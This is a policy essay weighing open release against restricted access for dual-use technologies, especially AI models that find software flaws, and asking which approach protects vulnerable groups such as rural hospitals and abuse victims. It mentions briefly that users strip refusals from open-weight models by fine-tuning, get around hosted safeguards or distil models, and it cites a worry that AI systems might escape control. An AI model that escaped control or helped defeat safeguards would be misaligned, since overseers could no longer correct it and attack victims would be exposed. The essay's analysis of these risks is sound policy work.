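# Open release versus restricted access to dangerous technologies: which protects the vulnerable?

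## What do open release and restricted access mean, and who are the vulnerable?

A dual-use technology can be used to protect or produce, and also to harm. For example, a small hospital with no security team could use an AI model that finds software flaws to learn where its own systems are weak, but a criminal could use the same model to find those weaknesses, lock the hospital's patient records and demand a ransom. Such models exist. *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google said its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw exposing sensitive data in software that hospitals use worldwide.

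Open release means making a dangerous technology, or the knowledge needed to build it, available to anyone, usually with no way to take it back. Restricted access means that someone decides who may use the technology and can refuse or withdraw permission. Supporters of each policy say it protects the vulnerable, meaning people who are likely to be attacked and poorly able to defend themselves. The argument is older than AI. People have had it about guns and about publishing software flaws. They have also had it about molecular manufacturing, a proposed way to build products with machines that place atoms or molecules exactly, before the technology exists.

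### The range of access

Most policies fall between secrecy and a free download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access to AI models, from models that outsiders cannot use to models whose every component anyone may download and reuse. For people who might be harmed, the levels differ mainly in who can monitor use, who can refuse it, and whether the developer can later change its decision.

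| Arrangement | Who can monitor use | Who can refuse use | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full withholding | The developer, whose own staff are the only users | The developer | There is nothing to undo, unless someone steals a copy |
| Hosted model, vetted users only | The provider | The provider, before the first request and at each one after | Yes |
| Hosted model, open to the public | The provider | The provider, request by request or by closing accounts | Yes |
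| Early access for chosen defenders, then public download | The provider, if it hosts the early phase; nobody after the download | The developer at first, then nobody | Only before the public release, and only if no recipient leaks a copy |
| Open weights with safeguards | Nobody | Nobody, apart from refusals built into the model, which users can remove | No |
| Open weights without safeguards | Nobody | Nobody | No |

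A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or by sending requests from their own programs. Every request passes through the provider, which can log it, refuse it or close the account it came from. But central control can also expose users' prompts to the provider and exclude people through price or eligibility rules, as Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical comparison of release policies. A women's shelter, for example, may have good reason not to send its residents' details to a technology company.

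Vetting means checking people or organisations before giving them access. Digital Health Insights (2026) reported that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public because the model was skilled at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to several large technology companies and to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. In a staged release, the developer gives access to progressively larger groups and watches for problems. When the early group consists of defenders, the period before everyone else gets the technology is a defender-first window.

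Most of these controls end when a developer releases open weights, meaning model files that anyone can download. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at this release, after which the developer can no longer update safety filters, revoke access, monitor usage patterns or shut the whole system down. A company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers can monitor those customers, but anyone who objects to being monitored can download the file and run it elsewhere.

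A downloaded model keeps some safeguards, but they are weak. Part of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from its training, so it remains in the file. Users can remove it by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on new examples they choose. Commey's model includes the assumptions that skilled attackers will do this and that the default refusals can still deter casual ones.

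### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them until the outputs are good, and for leading models it costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run, study and alter the model without repeating the training or contacting the developer. Many developers who publish weights withhold their training data and code, so "open-weight" is usually a more accurate description than "open-source".

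Each copy of an openly released model is complete and works on its own, so the developer cannot switch it off. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. More motivated users can find a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere. A developer who discovers a defect after release can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Licence terms do not help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

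A developer can release a withheld model later but cannot take back a released one. This asymmetry is a reason to hesitate, though delay can also do permanent harm, since releasing a protective tool later does not heal a patient who was harmed while it was withheld. The same asymmetry applies to published knowledge of any kind, and perhaps even more to a nanofactory, a proposed self-contained machine that could copy itself.

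Withholding model weights is also less secure than it sounds. A thief who copies them from a company's data centre gets a model whose safeguards won't hold. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but they cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and well-resourced attackers.

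### Who counts as vulnerable

Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, give the usual definition of vulnerability: an increased risk of harm, a decreased capacity to protect oneself, or both. It helps to separate how likely a person or organisation is to be attacked from how well they could prevent the harm or recover from it. Criminals attack large banks all the time, but a large bank employs specialists and can absorb losses, so it is not vulnerable in the sense that matters here.

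The ability to recover is an easily overlooked part of vulnerability. Rogers and colleagues describe a family whose home has flooded. If the family is insured and lives in a rich country with government help, the disruption lasts a few weeks. In a poor country with little or no support, the same flood can leave a family more or less permanently exposed to the next misfortune.

Rural hospitals in the United States do badly on both measures. About 60 million people depend on them, according to the American Hospital Association, and AHA (2025) describes them as short of the technology, staff and money to defend themselves. The Rural Health Information Hub adds that attackers may see them as easier targets for that reason, and that their remoteness makes it harder to move patients elsewhere after an attack. According to a 2025 Microsoft paper quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Rural Hospitals Turn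 to Threat Intelligence Networks to Strengthen Cybersecurity Defenses*, 69% of these hospitals do not use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and only 43% regularly scan their systems for vulnerabilities.

The two measures give different results in other cases. A small water utility might go years without anyone singling it out, yet have one overworked technician and serve a town that cannot wait long for water. A woman with a violent partner is almost certain to be attacked, by someone she knows who may have her passwords and may have handled her phone. How well she can protect herself depends heavily on her money, her friends and the local police. A child whose photographs are online may never attract a malicious stranger, but can do almost nothing to prevent misuse, since other people posted the pictures, and little to recover once altered versions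 circulate. A poor country facing an epidemic may have no attacker at all, but is vulnerable because it lacks defenses such as early detection and vaccine stockpiles when the disease arrives.

These people are also vulnerable to particular agents and threats, and protection against one may be useless against another. For example, a tool that keeps foreign hackers out of a hospital does not protect a woman from a husband who knows her password.

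### Three routes to protection

People at risk can use a technology to protect themselves, someone else can use it to protect them, or someone can keep it from people who would attack them. These approaches differ in who needs access to the technology and who must be denied it.

Flaw-finding AI models have become easier to use for self-defence. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours, and then reported it. The flaw was in a WordPress add-on used by more than 40,000 sites. Lack of skill therefore stops fewer defenders than it did, but it also stops fewer attackers, since a malicious beginner could have done the same work. The reporter also had six hours free, whereas a hospital's only technician would have to find the time and then get the flaw repaired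 without breaking anything. A hospital that has yet to turn on multi-factor authentication, an old and well-known precaution, will probably not start running flaw-finding models just because somebody publishes one.

For such places, help from others looks more promising. In September 2026 the security company Wiz reported that its AI scanning tools had found security gaps at hospitals and a rail operator. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI scanning tools found security gaps at rail operator and hospitals*, describes the effort as aimed at organisations with limited cyber resources. A month later South Carolina, the federal government and several technology companies began a six-month pilot of free support for the state's rural hospitals. Muoio (2026), in *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program*, reported that the pilot would also evaluate tools for use nationwide.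 The hospitals in these schemes don't need their own access to an advanced model if a helper with access has time to help them. However, a six-month pilot in one state reaches few of the places that could use such help.

Denial does not require the victim to do anything, which matters most for someone like the child, who cannot operate any defence. It works only while attackers cannot get the same capability another way, such as through theft, a rival's release or independent development.

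Of the three routes, only self-defence clearly needs wide access. Denial needs restriction, and helpers can work under either policy, although a restrictive one may leave out people such as a volunteer who looks after a charity's website and doesn't know they can apply for access.

### Three groups whose access matters

Whether a policy helps depends on who ends up with the technology, and Commey sorts the possible users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, have the money and skill to seek substitutes for whatever a developer withholds. They may steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries, use a comparable foreign model, or "distil" a hosted model by training a copy on its answers. Opportunistic attackers act only when a tool is cheap and easy to get, so their number grows as access gets easier. Dispersed defenders are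 the many separate maintainers, administrators and organisations that could use the technology for protection but often lack sophisticated adversaries' other ways of getting it.

The vulnerable and the defenders overlap only partly. The hospital's technician is a defender, but the child is not and depends on people who are. The two kinds of attacker are also rough categories. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. The violent partner shows why this could be useful. He may have no more technical skill than any other opportunist, but he can spend years on a single victim and keeps trying when the first tool fails.

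### What the powerful owe the vulnerable

A company that decides who gets a dangerous technology has usually promised nothing to the people its decision affects. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that it still has duties to them. *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) starts from duties that nearly everyone accepts, those towards family, friends and clients. The traditional explanation is that we took these duties on voluntarily. Goodin replies that we never chose many of them, and that in each case one party depends on what the other does. If this dependence creates the duty, we have duties to anyone especially vulnerable to our actions and choices, and those duties grow with our power over their interests.

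This supports both sharing protective tools and locking up dangerous ones. *The Vulnerability Principle* quotes a passage in which Goodin counts harms that come "through others' omissions or neglect" as well as harms from positive acts. A hospital is therefore vulnerable to a developer's decision to release a model if criminals use that model to attack it, and to a decision to withhold the model if criminals attack by other means through a hole the model would have found.

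Goodin also warns that exploitation becomes likely when one party has discretionary control over something that others need and cannot get elsewhere. A company that holds the only good defensive tool has that kind of control. Rogers and colleagues object that Goodin's principle of protecting people invites paternalism if it isn't matched by concern for their ability to act for themselves, and that policies meant to protect people can make them vulnerable in new ways. Both points count against restricting access, or at least against restricting it without giving the people it is meant to protect a say.

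Goodin thinks it makes no difference whether the person who can help also created the danger. Rogers and colleagues disagree. Following the philosopher Eva Kittay, they hold that how someone came to be vulnerable affects what others owe them. On their view, a developer whose released model arms an attacker may owe the victim more than one who merely failed to supply a defence. Anyone who finds this convincing has a reason to lean towards restriction, provided restriction actually keeps the attacker unarmed.

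## Why might wide access protect people at risk, and why might it endanger them?

In April 2000 *Wired* published a long warning about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Its author was Bill Joy, chief scientist and co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Dixon (2000) reported in *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems* that Joy called for a public discussion of the risks and raised the possibility that scientists might voluntarily give up research in these fields, which he called relinquishment. This goes further than restricted access, since nobody would have the technology at all, but the people who answered Joy worked out much of the case for open release.

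### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy had already given the core of his argument in a talk in October 1999, printed as Joy (2000), *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*. He said nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had one great advantage, because making them often took large-scale work, such as processing uranium, or knowledge and facilities that few people had. He argued that the new technologies were more likely to be small, portable and usable by small groups, which made them harder to control.

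He explained why to Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy*. Genetics and nanotechnology were turning into work done on computers, so the barrier to entry would fall very low and eventually disappear. These technologies could also produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, flu spreads from the first person to catch it, so a single release could do harm far beyond the scale of the original act. Defence would also have to be perfect, because a population must stop every dangerous virus, including ones nobody has seen before.

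Joy worried more about a normal business venture causing a disaster nobody foresaw than about a James Bond villain. If he was right, vetting users for bad intentions would miss the main danger.

Relinquishing a technology also harms people, including some of the most vulnerable, and Joy acknowledged this. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) cites a 2001 newspaper report in which Joy suggested that science should perhaps stop manipulating genes, even if a new therapy might save a child from incurable cancer. "I could imagine letting someone suffer to protect the group," he said.

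### Kurzweil and Reynolds reply

The inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and had brought some of them to his attention. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) rejected the remedy of giving up whole fields, arguing that it would deny treatment to millions of people with cancer. He argued that it would also drive the research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

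Kurzweil wanted a much narrower kind of relinquishment. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that researchers should not build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was the "broadcast architecture", a design in which a self-copying machine has to fetch its instructions from a secure central server. This builds restricted access into the machine, because whoever runs the server can stop the copying, just as whoever hosts an AI model can cut off its use.

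Kurzweil offered computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but an "immune system" of countermeasures developed, and he put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit of computers. But this compares totals, and the benefits to other users don't compensate a hospital that has lost its patient records. Computer users can also recover when defences fail, since an administrator can restore a machine from a backup. Kurzweil expected people to respond far more intensely to a lethal threat than to computer viruses, and they probably would, but that response can still come too late.

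Glenn Reynolds, a law professor, thought that limits on nanotechnology research might make people less safe, and he wanted the research to go faster. In a reply quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*, he accepted that dangerous uses might have the advantage while the technology was young, but thought people could probably contain them once it matured. Limits on research might delay protective technologies and so lengthen the "window of vulnerability" between the arrival of a weapon and the arrival of a defence. Peterson, in *Reynolds advocates faster nano/AI R&D for safety reasons*, quotes his examples of war rockets, which came before missile interceptors, and biological warfare, which came before antibiotics.

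Suppose that if development runs at full speed, a weapon arrives in year 10 and the defence in year 15, leaving people exposed for five years. At half speed, the weapon arrives in year 20 and the defence in year 30. The window of exposure doubles, as Reynolds feared, but it also opens ten years later, which gives people more time to prepare in other ways. If a rule delays the weapon more than the defence, the window shrinks. Reynolds's concern therefore applies only if limits delay defences by more years than weapons, or if the weapon already exists. A ban on a whole field could easily delay defences more, but a rule that withholds one pathogen's recipe while paying for vaccines probably would not.

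His argument is also about the speed of research, which is separate from who gets the results. A government laboratory could develop a defence quickly without publishing anything.

In his 2003 article, Reynolds added that a ban would be hard to define and that researchers could easily evade it. A narrow ban would miss research that leads to the same devices, while a broad one would also cover computer-chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology. Inspectors would have little to look for, since the main tools were computers and inexpensive microscopes that laboratories often built themselves. He thought the biggest problem was that a ban would have to be universal and perfect. If it stopped 99.999% of research but missed a few projects in rogue states, those states would have the technology and everyone else would lack countermeasures.

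Joy had said much the same about defence, so each man was demanding that the other's remedy be perfect. Reynolds's demand seems too strong as a general rule. Controls on nuclear weapons have been far from perfect, but they have kept the bomb to a handful of governments and away from private individuals. They worked largely because uranium plants are big and hard to hide, as Joy pointed out. So whether a restriction can work despite leaks depends a lot on how visible the forbidden activity is.

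Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, thought this kind of debate ignored the ways societies slow technologies down. Genetically modified crops, for example, looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until protests, boycotts and regulation slowed them. Licensing StarLink, a modified maize, earned its maker less than $1 million, while dealing with contaminated crops was costing the company hundreds of millions. Such pressure could restrain the careless businesses that Joy feared most, but it would do little to stop a clandestine group that has no customers to lose.

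### Cascio's case for openness

The futurist Jamais Cascio debated Joy in April 2000. Joy wanted an international body to control these technologies, while Cascio thought openness would be safer. *Open the Future* (Cascio, 2004) sets out his argument, which rests on five independent claims.

Cascio thinks determined attackers will get the technology "no matter how much we try to restrict access". This is plausible for sophisticated adversaries, but much less so for opportunistic attackers such as a bored teenager. Even a capable group may need months to get it, which gives defenders time to prepare. The claim justifies open release only if nearly everyone who would do serious harm can get a substitute quickly and cheaply. Formal models such as Commey's examine how many of them can.

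**Knowledge that enables attack also enables defence.** Cascio's argument is strongest for software, where a repair is itself information that a maintainer can send to every user at almost no cost. Defence is harder in biology. A published genome may help researchers design a vaccine, but someone still has to test it, manufacture it and inject it into millions of people, while a contagious germ copies and spreads itself. The claim holds where defenders can turn knowledge into protection about as fast as attackers can turn it into harm, and where someone does this for people who can't do it themselves.

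**Well-meaning people far outnumber attackers.** Cascio concedes that terrorists and dictators will use open information to make weapons, but he replies that they already make them under restriction, and that openness would add millions of people who understand the technology and want to help. Their numbers help only if they are working on the threat in question and their combined efforts protect the person under attack. They help much less when a single successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe.

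**Many people respond faster than an agency.** Early in 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it was upgrading its air-quality monitors to detect some germs that terrorists might use. The analysis took so much computing time that it limited the number of monitors and the variety of germs. Cascio proposed sending the data to millions of home computers instead, an idea he took from Folding@Home, a project in which tens of thousands of volunteers lend their computers to research on how proteins fold. Any biologist could then download the data from a suspected attack and start work on countermeasures.

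Enlisting the public in defense is a good idea, but it doesn't require open release of anything dangerous. Folding@Home volunteers lend processing time without needing to know any biology, and an agency could accept such help while keeping a pathogen's design secret. Publishing the readings from pathogen monitors could even show an attacker which germs they miss. Open-source software is a better example of wide access helping defenders, because outsiders need to read the code to find its flaws. Even then, somebody competent has to look, the maintainers have to fix what is found, and users have to install the fix. A rural hospital without multi-factor authentication may not install it.

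**Secrecy favours the powerful.** Cascio worries about secret government programmes and about companies that can deny a defect as long as outsiders cannot inspect the product. He thinks the public suffers when people pursue power in secret. Goodin similarly warns that whoever controls something others need can exploit them. But restricted access need not be secret. A regulator could publish the rules, the names of those who have access and the reasons for each refusal, and let outsiders challenge them. Openness also does not make people equal, since those with the most computers and staff can do the most with anything published. The argument from secrecy supports open release if the realistic alternative is unaccountable control and ordinary people can use what becomes public.

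Cascio's practical proposals were also milder than his argument. He wanted fewer limits on academic publication, open software in public institutions, and publicly funded research in the public domain. He thought half-measures were better than a total clampdown. A government could adopt most of these proposals and still withhold the instructions for making a dangerous virus.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

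In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if some technology made mass destruction easy, such as home biology tools that let anybody with basic training kill millions. He calls a world vulnerable, roughly, if civilisation would almost certainly be devastated by default once technology reaches a certain level. "By default" means that policing and global government stay as limited as they are now, and that people have a wide range of motives.

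Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial or harmless, but a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn a black ball yet, and we don't know how to undo an invention once it has been made.

*Notes: The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reader's summary of Bostrom's paper, describes "easy nukes", a thought experiment about a possible black ball. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce, but Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could make one by electrifying a wire between two panes of glass. Nobody could ban glass and wire, and very few people willing to use such a bomb could destroy city after city. Knowing exactly how the weapon worked would not help residents defend themselves. In this world, Cascio's second claim would be false and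 his third would not matter.

Bostrom's paper discusses ways to survive, including preventive policing so effective that it can stop nearly anyone from acting. The press report *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity* describes his "freedom tag", a device fitted to everyone that would transmit encrypted audio and video and detect suspicious behaviour. He estimated that tags for everyone, at $140 each, would cost less than 1% of the world's yearly output.

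Bostrom's case for surveillance and global government is conditional, though critics often treat it as a recommendation. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes his qualification that the case is "roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true". He also discusses the downsides.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a tentative online critique, objects that worldwide surveillance would make lasting totalitarianism, itself a catastrophe, more likely. Surveillance that lets a government see every terrorist plot would also let it see every attempt to vote it out or overthrow it. Even without a world dictator, the tags could hurt vulnerable people. A woman hiding from a husband who works for the police, for example, would have good reason to fear a device that records where she sleeps.

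The economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage. Many people in the technology industry say they are, though Bostrom does not claim that our world is vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson wrote that he had yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or anything else on his list. He also warned that extreme and very unlikely cases make a poor basis for policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law.

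Hanson's demand for data is reasonable, and it makes the thought experiment weak evidence for restricting any particular technology. But a technology that could cause one enormous disaster would not show up as a trend beforehand. Anyone who fears the surveillance Bostrom discusses also has a reason to support some narrower restrictions early on. Withholding one dangerous recipe limits a few people's freedom, but watching everyone may be the only option left once the recipe is widely available.

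### A million holders

Suppose that each person who has some technology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it, on purpose or by accident. These are the chances of at least one catastrophe in a year:

| People with the technology | No defence | A defence that stops 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | Nearly 100% | 63% |

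To get these figures, start with the chance that one holder causes no catastrophe, which is 1 − *p*, where *p* is one in a million. The chance that none of *N* holders does so is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is everything else:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A defence that stops 99% of attempts reduces *p* to one in a hundred million. With a million holders, this lowers the yearly chance from 63% to about 1%, which still adds up to about 63% over a century.

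The calculation assumes that holders act independently, but real attackers copy each other. If the average number of attempts stays the same but they come in clusters, more years pass without an attempt and the bad years are worse. The calculation also gives every holder the same *p*. A vetted thousand might be safer than average, in which case the table understates the benefit of restriction. But if the people most likely to cause a catastrophe are among the first to get the technology, by theft or otherwise, also giving it to a million harmless people adds little risk.

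It also assumes that one success is enough to cause disaster. This is true of a pandemic or Bostrom's easy nuclear weapon, but not of most crime. If a defence stops 99% of ransomware attacks, 99% of the hospitals that would have been hit keep their records. Society can withstand the remaining 1% of attacks, although the hospitals they hit are still harmed.

Cascio would object that the defence is fixed in the table, whereas he argues that it improves with more holders. But if the number of holders grows from a thousand to a million, the defence must stop 99.9% of attempts just to keep the yearly risk at 0.1%. An improvement on that scale is conceivable in software, where one good repair can protect every user who installs it, but much harder to imagine for a new virus.

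### The argument in 2026

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has revived much of Cascio's argument in the case of AI. In July 2025 he was fairly cautious. Fortune (2025) reported his view that superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people in all fields, would raise "novel safety concerns", and took this as a sign that Meta might release fewer open models. A year later he was arguing for giving superintelligence to everyone, first in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece on 28 July, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), and then at greater length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August.

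His main idea is that safety comes from a balance of power. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, people would use them to repair every system, including the "long tail" of small ones. He adds that open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find its flaws.

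The comparison with lawyers omits the judge and the rules that give the weaker side its turn to speak. There is no judge between a hospital and a ransomware gang, and the gang chooses when to attack. The hospital also needs someone to run the AI on its systems and install the repairs.

Zuckerberg doesn't rely on equal access alone for safety, either. He says society must ensure that the defenders who keep bad actors in check always have more power and resources, and he expects them to have more computing power and sometimes better models. He proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, and engineers to help, so that it can repair critical systems early. That amounts to a defender-first window, although he wants it to delay public release as little as possible. If police forces and large companies hold most of the defenders' advantage, a women's shelter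 benefits only if they use it on the shelter's behalf.

Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology. In the August essay he urges extra humility because history offers few precedents, but he also notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem. He would control physical materials, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Waiting for harmful examples is a bad plan if the first could be a pandemic, though it is sensible when each one is small.

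David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, answered the opinion piece that same week in an article republished by Open Forum as *Balance of terror*. He sees no reason to expect a stable balance. Cold War strategists spent whole careers working to keep the peace between two main nuclear powers, and universal access would mean 8.3 billion players. He argues that open-source software is a poor comparison because having many people read the code helps find accidental flaws, whereas the worry about open-weight models is deliberate misuse by people who can remove the safeguards. He also rejects the idea that AI must either be given to everyone or be concentrated in a few hands, since elected governments could regulate access.

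Wroe writes that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from his strategy, and thinks that a strategy that needs an exception for the most dangerous use can't be very reliable against cyberattacks. This is only partly right. A software repair costs almost nothing to distribute, and most cyberattacks are far from catastrophic, so wide access could be right for software even if it is wrong for biology. But if so, a balance of power provides safety only where defence is fast and failures are survivable, and Zuckerberg would have to show that this is true of each technology he wants to distribute.

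Wroe's point about the transition is harder to answer. Even if universal access eventually led to secure systems, a period of "cyber and other security carnage" might come first. Zuckerberg says his claim about software will be "definitively true" only once AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, attackers would have the new tools while many organisations still ran old code, and those with the least money and staff would often be the slowest to replace it.

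Meta has begun to act on Zuckerberg's argument. In August Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the company was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would soon do the same for a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases. The newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power over AI, when AI systems might escape control. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for "pacing" AI development, but Zuckerberg did not, as Yank-Jacobs (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*. His August essay gives a reason: delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead. A slower pace would give hospitals and small utilities more time to repair their systems, provided that the developers whose models their attackers use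 also slowed down.

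## Whom does withholding a technology delay?

A developer that withholds a model delays only the people who cannot get an equally good one elsewhere. If a ransomware gang can steal the model or use a foreign rival's while a hospital's technician has to wait for permission, withholding it delays the hospital more than the gang. But it might also stop a teenager who would download a free model and would never steal one. Whether the hospital is safer depends on how long the technician, the gang and the teenager would each have to wait, and what each would do with the model.

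### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of an open model is the risk it adds beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search. A model that describes a dangerous germ adds little risk if Wikipedia describes it just as well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating marginal risk in six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates how much of the harm already happens without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions.

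Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete analysis may still be right.

In their own preliminary analyses, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used open models for this. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, people with no skill could then use the result, and many of these models ran on a phone or laptop.

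The judgement about software is now out of date. It depended on defenders keeping their better access to the best tools, and on improved models not dramatically changing the balance between attackers and defenders. By 2026 Anthropic was withholding a model because of its skill at exploiting software flaws, and a reporter who couldn't code had found a critical flaw with free models. Analysts therefore have to re-estimate marginal risk for each generation of models, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives. Even a comparison that is accurate on release day can become wrong later, because users can fine-tune the model and weaken its protections.

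The answer also depends on what an open model is compared with. It adds a lot of risk compared with a model that nobody outside the company can use, but less compared with a hosted model whose safeguards users regularly get around. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. They say their method is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it leaves out the benefits of releasing and the downsides of not releasing. The method also covers only threats that somebody has already thought of.

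Judging a release by its marginal risk can mislead when many developers do it. Suppose ten companies release models in turn, each slightly more capable than the last. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds little to what people can already download, but together the releases give attackers a dangerous model where they once had a harmless one. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) says researchers should therefore ignore the argument that somebody else will publish soon anyway, and ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make.

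This is a good rule for a government or an industry body, which can influence all ten companies. It is less convincing for a single company whose rivals will publish regardless. If that company withholds a tool, it may deprive defenders of it for a while without delaying attackers much.

### What attackers and defenders gain from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Who falls into the zone depends on what the researchers publish. A scientific insight mainly helps capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Trained weights help people who cannot afford to train a model, and an easy-to-use tool helps the least skilled.

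Release can help defenders only if they lack the knowledge and are able to use it. Even then, it protects people only if a solution exists, someone works on it, and it reaches those at risk. In 2003 a researcher published a paper showing how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system by hand in every building. A tenant who read the paper learned about a danger but could do little about it. A software company, by contrast, can often send a repair to all its users through an automatic update.

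Some knowledge barely helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe's example is the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, which is useful for making a bomb but not for building a better shelter.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" suggests that many misuses of AI are more like the weakness in master-keyed locks, which is hard to fix, than like a software flaw. For example, criminals have already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. Trusting a familiar voice is a useful habit, and no software update can replace it. The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

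That conclusion is still persuasive for voice cloning, but less so for models that find software flaws, since many of the flaws they find can be fixed with code. Shevlane and Dafoe also observed that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies, which could make the discovery themselves and so gain little from publication. A small hospital could not make the discovery itself, but it would also struggle to use it, so it falls outside the Goldilocks zone at the opposite end from the large companies.

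### What happens when both sides get stronger

An open release gives attackers and defenders the same capability, so it matters whether one side benefits more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study this question with simple models in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They find that the offence-defence balance, which is how much a unit of capability helps attackers compared with defenders, can change with the amount invested. In their models of both invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

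Their cyberattack model has a piece of software with *N* flaws. The attacker puts in effort *A* and the defender effort *D*, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The two sides search independently. The expected number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed is:

S = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

Here min means the smaller of two numbers, and we use it because nobody can find more flaws than there are. The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of flaws the defender has missed.

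Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, they will rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use about nine. If each finds 50, the attacker can use about 25. But if each finds 90, the defender has missed only ten, and the attacker can use about nine again. If each finds all 100, the attacker can use none. Attackers benefit early on because they need only one flaw while defenders have to find them all, but the number of flaws is finite, so defenders benefit later.

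The formula treats a flaw as fixed once the defender finds it, but a hospital is protected only after someone installs the patch. The last column below extends the calculation to an organisation that installs a random half of the patches.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Flaws usable against an organisation that installs every repair | Flaws usable against one that installs half |
|---|---|---|
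| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

When both sides go from finding 50 flaws to finding 90, the careful organisation becomes much safer, but the careless one becomes less safe and never reaches the point where more effort on both sides helps it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses Garfinkel and Dafoe's result in relation to such "trailing-edge" organisations, which have few resources for security.

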